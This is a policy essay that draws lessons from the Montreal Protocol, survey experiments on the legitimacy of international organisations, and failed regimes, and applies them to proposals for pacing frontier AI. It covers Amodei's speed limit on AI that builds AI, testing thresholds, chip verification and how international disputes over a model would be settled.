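The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Industrialised countries had used more than four-fifths of them. China and India, where few households yet had a refrigerator, refused to join. They objected to paying for a problem that others had caused, and India feared having to buy patented substitutes from the same companies that had sold CFCs.

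The Montreal Protocol originally gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to meet each limit, but this was not enough to bring in China and India. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that spends the money, and the committee cannot make a decision if most of them object.

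| Chemicals | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Ended by 1996 | Ended by 2010 |
| HCFCs, the first main substitutes | Ended by 2020, except for some servicing | To end by 2030, with a similar exception |
| HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | Cuts from 2019 | Freeze from 2024 or 2028, then cuts |

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. An amendment adopted in Kigali in 2016 added limits on HFCs. The secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all the countries bound by the amendment met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. By then the protocol's Multilateral Fund had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 developing countries,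 an average of less than $2 million each.

Donors are committing less money. They had agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but in November 2026 members settled on $695 million for the next three years. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The secretariat calls the result adequate, and the large carryover suggests that money had been coming in faster than countries could spend it. However, $695 million is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

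Money did not prevent every violation either. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, which had taken money from the fund to stop using CFC-11, denied that the problem was large but shut down illegal producers, and emissions fell within about a year. Exposing the violation required neither inspectors nor spies, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, now also exceed reported emissions. At the November meeting, members encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on new monitoring stations.

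### What survey experiments add

These histories cannot show which feature of a regime made people accept it, because each regime combined several. Survey experiments can separate the effects of these features, but only for hypothetical regimes.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some people read one favourable sentence about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. One such sentence said that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group rated their confidence without reading anything.

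| What the sentence described | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Support for democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Openness | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Solving problems | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant but small. The largest was about the size of the control group's gap between confidence in the UN on security and confidence in the IMF. An equal say had the weakest effect. On security, only openness and support for democracy made a clear difference, and on climate change no feature did, although the smaller groups made effects harder to detect. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) extended the analysis to regional organisations and found that fewer features mattered there than for global ones.

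This fits poorly with Dembinski's view that African reactions in 2011 depended on being heard. But the African Union's leaders had themselves been ignored, whereas an ordinary citizen loses little when an organisation ignores her government. Officials may also judge procedure differently from the public. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, described a fictional organisation to 978 officials from 35 real ones and asked whether its members would obey its rules. Officials expected more compliance when all members could take part in decisions than when a few powerful ones dominated. The difference was 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The power to impose economic sanctions, instead of only naming and shaming, added 0.17. Adding inspections to states' own reports made no clear difference.

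Only about 8 percent of invited officials replied, and their opinions concern expected obedience rather than legitimacy. Still, their answers suggest that fair procedure and real penalties can work together. The OPCW combined the two when its members suspended Syria's rights by an open vote and later restored them.

People also judge a procedure partly by what it does for them. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about possible UN reforms. Many wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over states, but their support for a given reform depended on whether it would give their own country more or less influence.

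An organisation may struggle to improve its reputation by praising itself. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the international organisations themselves, and criticism changed opinions more than praise. When Russia calls the OPCW politicised, a denial from the OPCW will probably persuade fewer people than a defence by governments they already trust.

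None of these experiments tested what would restore people's confidence after someone had misused a rule. They show what makes an organisation more attractive in ordinary times, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery from a dispute.

### The same features in rules that failed

It is easy to find the secret of success in a list of survivors. Other rules had similar features and did much worse.

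The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, imposes the same ban on every member. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them. Rules that apply equally to all states therefore seem to need some way to check that powerful states follow them.

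COVAX, the scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines, was meant to share benefits as the influenza framework does. It aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about half, because richer countries had bought doses first and India stopped exporting vaccines. The influenza framework has contracts that COVAX lacked when it started, but governments could override those contracts too.

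Easier terms for latecomers can themselves cause a grievance. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases but set no limits for developing ones. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty, partly because it would not limit China's emissions, and the United States never joined. The Montreal Protocol had avoided this problem by giving developing countries more time to meet the same final limit on CFCs, a difference rich countries could accept because it was temporary.

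The ozone treaty also dealt with an easier problem. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and companies quickly found substitutes for most uses, some cheaper than the originals. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries joined partly to keep customers and suppliers. A fund of a few hundred million dollars a year could not have paid the world to give up coal. Cheap substitutes probably made the phase-out affordable, but the fund better explains why China and India joined when they did.

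Wide acceptance can also mean that a rule no longer requires much, as happened with the responsibility to protect (R2P). This is true of some of the agreement in these three regimes. Governments can easily tolerate challenge inspections that nobody requests, or a decision on HFC-23 that only encourages them to share data. But the OPCW's members gave it a stronger power in 2018 over the objections of Russia, China and India, and none of the three left. WHO's members are still looking for an annex to the Pandemic Agreement that nearly everyone can accept, and no government has been able to sign the agreement in the eighteen months since its adoption.

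## Applying the design lessons to frontier AI

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei followed his September call for pacing with an outline of the law he wanted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the model. The government could block its release, its use inside the company, or the training itself.

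Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, not the 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. A critic could say that the company wants the law to impose a delay on its rivals that it will not accept itself. The reply is that a company waiting 90 days alone would lose ground to competitors that did not wait, which is why Amodei wants a law.

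Amodei wrote these terms for legislators to adopt country by country. Suppose several governments turned them into an agreement requiring any developer whose model passes a capability threshold to submit it to outside testing, and to wait before using it to build a stronger one. The American government could run this agreement alone, or it could be run by a body made up of governments that have frontier developers, governments that have none, and independent scientists. The two versions would attract different objections even if their wording were identical.

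### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide what "significantly more capable" means. An American agency could define it quickly and revise the definition as models change. But the agency would also be deciding which companies have to wait, and other governments would suspect it of favoring American companies. Critics at home who share Karpf's worry about self-regulation would suspect the companies of writing the definition themselves, since they know most about their own models. OpenAI's leaders published their own plan for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the plan doesn't specify who would enforce it.

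Rules that count computing operations leave less room for suspicion than rules that rely on judgements about capabilities. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a scheme that builds on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but acknowledges that it would make less sense if better algorithms let developers build more capable models with fewer operations.

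Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland disagrees. Two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want companies to publish how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

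Amodei's version targets the actual danger more closely, but it needs someone to judge when a model has become dangerous. That is acceptable if other governments trust the judge. If they don't, a cruder limit that anyone can check may keep more support.

A mixed body would have trouble agreeing on any threshold. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments planned to work out thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. The agreement could avoid this outcome by including in its text a first threshold that would stay in force until members agreed on a better one.

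The UN's scientific panel on AI could advise on where the line should go. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals and have begun publishing findings. The panel's mandate excludes military uses and allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it. It could therefore identify which capabilities look dangerous, but someone else would have to set the threshold and test the models. American opposition would also make it easier for the US government to ignore the panel's advice.

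### Who tests

US government testers have legal powers over most of the leading developers and access to the classified knowledge of weapons that some tests require. But other governments would have to take their results on trust, since nobody abroad could tell whether the testers had been lenient with an American model. If a Chinese model failed, Beijing would call the result a trade barrier. Using a private tester does not fully solve this, because the tester may also be American. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and is independent of the company, assess its models and safety practices.

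The main objection to a mixed team is that test results can be dangerous in themselves. Proof that a model can break into the software of a power grid may include the method, and every extra reader is someone who might leak or use it. Foreign testers could also learn a company's trade secrets. Amodei would make serious incidents public but reserve sensitive details for evaluators or regulators. An international body could divide the results further:

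- Everyone learns whether the model passed, what kind of danger the testers looked for and how confident they are.
- Member governments also see the scores and the test methods, with warnings about any weak software they use themselves.
- Only a small team with security clearance sees working attacks or laboratory instructions.

Most governments would still be relying on that small team. They would have more reason to believe it if its members came from several countries, including one not allied with the developer's government, and if any member could announce a disagreement without revealing the details. The US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese official examine Anthropic's best model, and the Chinese government would be just as reluctant to let an American examine DeepSeek's, but both might accept someone from Brazil or Switzerland.

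Some checks reveal very little about a developer's work. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. The response time can also show whether a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. Inspectors who visit a data centre could examine a few random racks solely to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips.

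These methods can help detect a secret training run, but the wait forbids a particular use of a finished model. During the wait, the developer may still be running the model for other purposes. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). A chip doing safety research looks much like a chip doing forbidden research. The audited accounts that Larsen and Dean propose would help with this problem. But a researcher who asks the new model for one good idea about its successor uses almost no computing power, and probably only someone inside the company would notice.

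The embedded evaluators are the most important part of the scheme and the most open to accusations of spying. They should work for the body that runs the agreement, as UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN, and have no duty to report to their home governments.

### Who may invoke the rule, and against whom

Existing proposals give the power to different people.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who applies it | Who has to comply |
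|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A model's capabilities | The government that passes the law | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Belfield's chip agreement | A country's failure to meet agreed safeguards | Chip-exporting countries | Countries that want advanced chips |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Computing power used in training | A coalition led by the United States and China | Every member, including those two |
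| Larsen and Dean's plan | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Companies, with an independent auditor | AI companies |

If the American government ran the agreement, it could order American developers to submit to tests, but it could only pressure Chinese developers by refusing them chips, which it mostly does already, however carefully they behave. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei backs three bills on restricting chips alongside his safety rules. A Chinese developer could therefore pass the same test as Anthropic, wait the same 90 days and still be refused chips. The Chinese government could then fairly say that the penalty depended on nationality.

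Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries kept to them. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied, and a country that fell short could regain access by improving. Belfield concedes that critics might see the same unfair divide as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. He argues that current controls are worse because they don't let countries regain access by improving their conduct.

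He is right, provided China can really qualify. If members only ever approved allies, the agency would make an existing blockade look like a neutral safety rule, and the charge of pretext would be stronger than it is now. If the offer were real, people who, like Amodei, want both safer AI and a lasting lead over China would have to choose between them, because a careful Chinese laboratory would get the chips and the lead would shrink. A government might refuse that trade for military reasons, but it should then defend the refusal on those grounds.

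In the mixed version, any member could request a test of any developer's model, including an American one. A rival could use this to harass a developer by demanding a test just to delay a product. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the body could have a few hours or days to vote down a frivolous request. The developer's own government should not have a vote. The United States would probably find that hard to accept, and China might too.

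Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal to humanity, tried to solve this in November 2025. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the United States and China lead the coalition jointly. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and requires members to keep any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips in a monitored facility.

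The draft calls for a halt rather than a wait and applies the same ban to the United States and China, so it answers Beijing's complaint better than any purely American scheme does. Other countries could still object because the draft lets people keep using existing models, which would keep today's leading companies ahead, and because its chip limit would apply to universities in countries that never joined the race.

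In September 2026, the White House and China took a much smaller step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. The hotline could also carry a notice that a developer had passed the threshold and begun its wait, without giving either government power over the other's companies.

### What those who comply receive

Under this agreement, a developer loses up to three months of a model's usefulness in research, so it will look for a way to avoid the agreement unless it gets something in return. The simplest reward would be a single test that every member accepts. Belfield expects companies to want this, because otherwise they would have to give slightly different information to a dozen regulators. But the American government cannot promise that other members will accept the test.

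Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the rules. This makes complying less attractive, but it helps answer David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since an established company could not escape liability in court by showing that it had passed a test.

Countries without frontier developers have little to give up directly, but they would be supporting chip restrictions and accepting other people's judgement of what is dangerous. The obvious thing to offer them in return is computing power. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District,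 argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips and systems nobody monitors. He suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services. France's national AI commission proposed a broader scheme in 2024, "1% AI", to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Washington could set up such a scheme faster than an international body could, but it could also cut a country off over an unrelated dispute, and recipients would see the computing time as a reward for loyalty. A mixed body could fix each country's share in advance by contract, as the World Health Organization does with influenza vaccines. Donors would object to the cost and might worry about helping someone build a dangerous model. That risk is manageable, because a health ministry adapting a small model to local languages needs far less computing power than a frontier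 developer, and a cloud provider can detect when a customer starts a much larger job.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's government proposed in July 2025, would for now be best suited to sharing the rewards of a pacing agreement. The training places China has offered developing countries are a real benefit, but the organisation has no announced role in testing models. If it began setting safety rules under Chinese leadership, Western governments would probably complain of gatekeeping, with as much justification as Beijing has now.

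### How a disputed use ends

Suppose the testers find that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the agency extends the wait from 90 days to a year. The developer replies that the test was badly designed, or that it has since fixed the problem.

Amodei wants the government to follow a "well-defined administrative process" when it blocks a model, so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. He has good reason to ask for this after the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. An American company could also go to court, but a hospital in Nairobi that was waiting for the model, or a Chinese developer that had lost its supply of chips, would have much less chance of a hearing there.

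A mixed body could make every extension of a restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless a review panel renewed it. Those who wanted the restriction to continue would then have to win the vote, whereas over Libya the governments using force could veto any attempt to stop them. The original order should also name the test and the result that would end the restriction. The developer would then know what it had to do, unlike Iraq, which had little reason to believe that sanctions would ever end. The panel would see the secret evidence and publish its reasons without revealing that evidence.

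Automatic expiry encourages stalling. A developer might withhold documents until the 60 days ran out, so the clock should stop until it hands them over. It would be worse if the panel split along political lines and released a dangerous model, so the developer's own government should keep the power to hold the model under its own law. Other countries would have little reason to resent this if the hold applied equally to customers at home and abroad, because governments are mostly accused of using safety as a pretext when they restrict other countries' companies rather than their own.

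Members also need a reason to stay after losing a dispute. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new ones make them obsolete within months or years. A country that left his proposed agreement would soon fall behind. That would keep membership high, but as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, high membership would not show that members thought the rules were fair.

### Can a wide agreement keep up?

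International bodies are slow. IAEA members settled on a model agreement for inspections thirteen years after the agency was founded, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. He also notes, according to Parekh, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. An agreement that needed a hundred signatures before the first test could easily come too late.

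But the United States could meet the first test before other countries sign, by imposing the rule on its own companies and then inviting others to join on the same terms. Other governments would see a limit on American development before being asked to accept one themselves. Going first would also avoid the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of about two months in reaching AI that can match the best human researchers, which is well within the American lead.

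This works only if a short wait is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models remain once AI is improving itself, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days.

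A long wait requires having China and others inside the agreement, but bringing them in takes more time than a short wait allows. People who expect the danger to be hard to solve have the strongest reason to include them, even though they also think there is the least time to do so.

Individual decisions need not be slow, though. The testers can work during the wait, which gives a mixed panel 60 to 90 days to reach a finding. If the panel missed the deadline, the home government's decision would stand until the panel finished.

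The other worry is that a wide body will produce only statements that nobody could object to. The World Internet Conference's framework, which researchers reposted online in November 2026, shows how much a wide agreement would have to cover. It calls for the UN-centred system to be inclusive, authoritative and efficient at once. It also objects to strategic measures "under the guise of 'technology control'", a phrase the American government would not sign. The framework's writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, so the American government would probably not see it as a neutral starting point either.

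The work could be divided between a small technical group, which would adjust the threshold and run the tests, and an assembly open to every country, which would appoint the group's members, approve its budget and hear appeals. The assembly could argue about principles without delaying the tests. Countries outside the technical group might call it another club, and they would be right if only countries with frontier developers could sit on it. Reserving half the seats for countries without them, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for developing countries, would give those countries a say in the most important decisions. The United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted on the safety of their own companies' models, which neither has yet offered to do.
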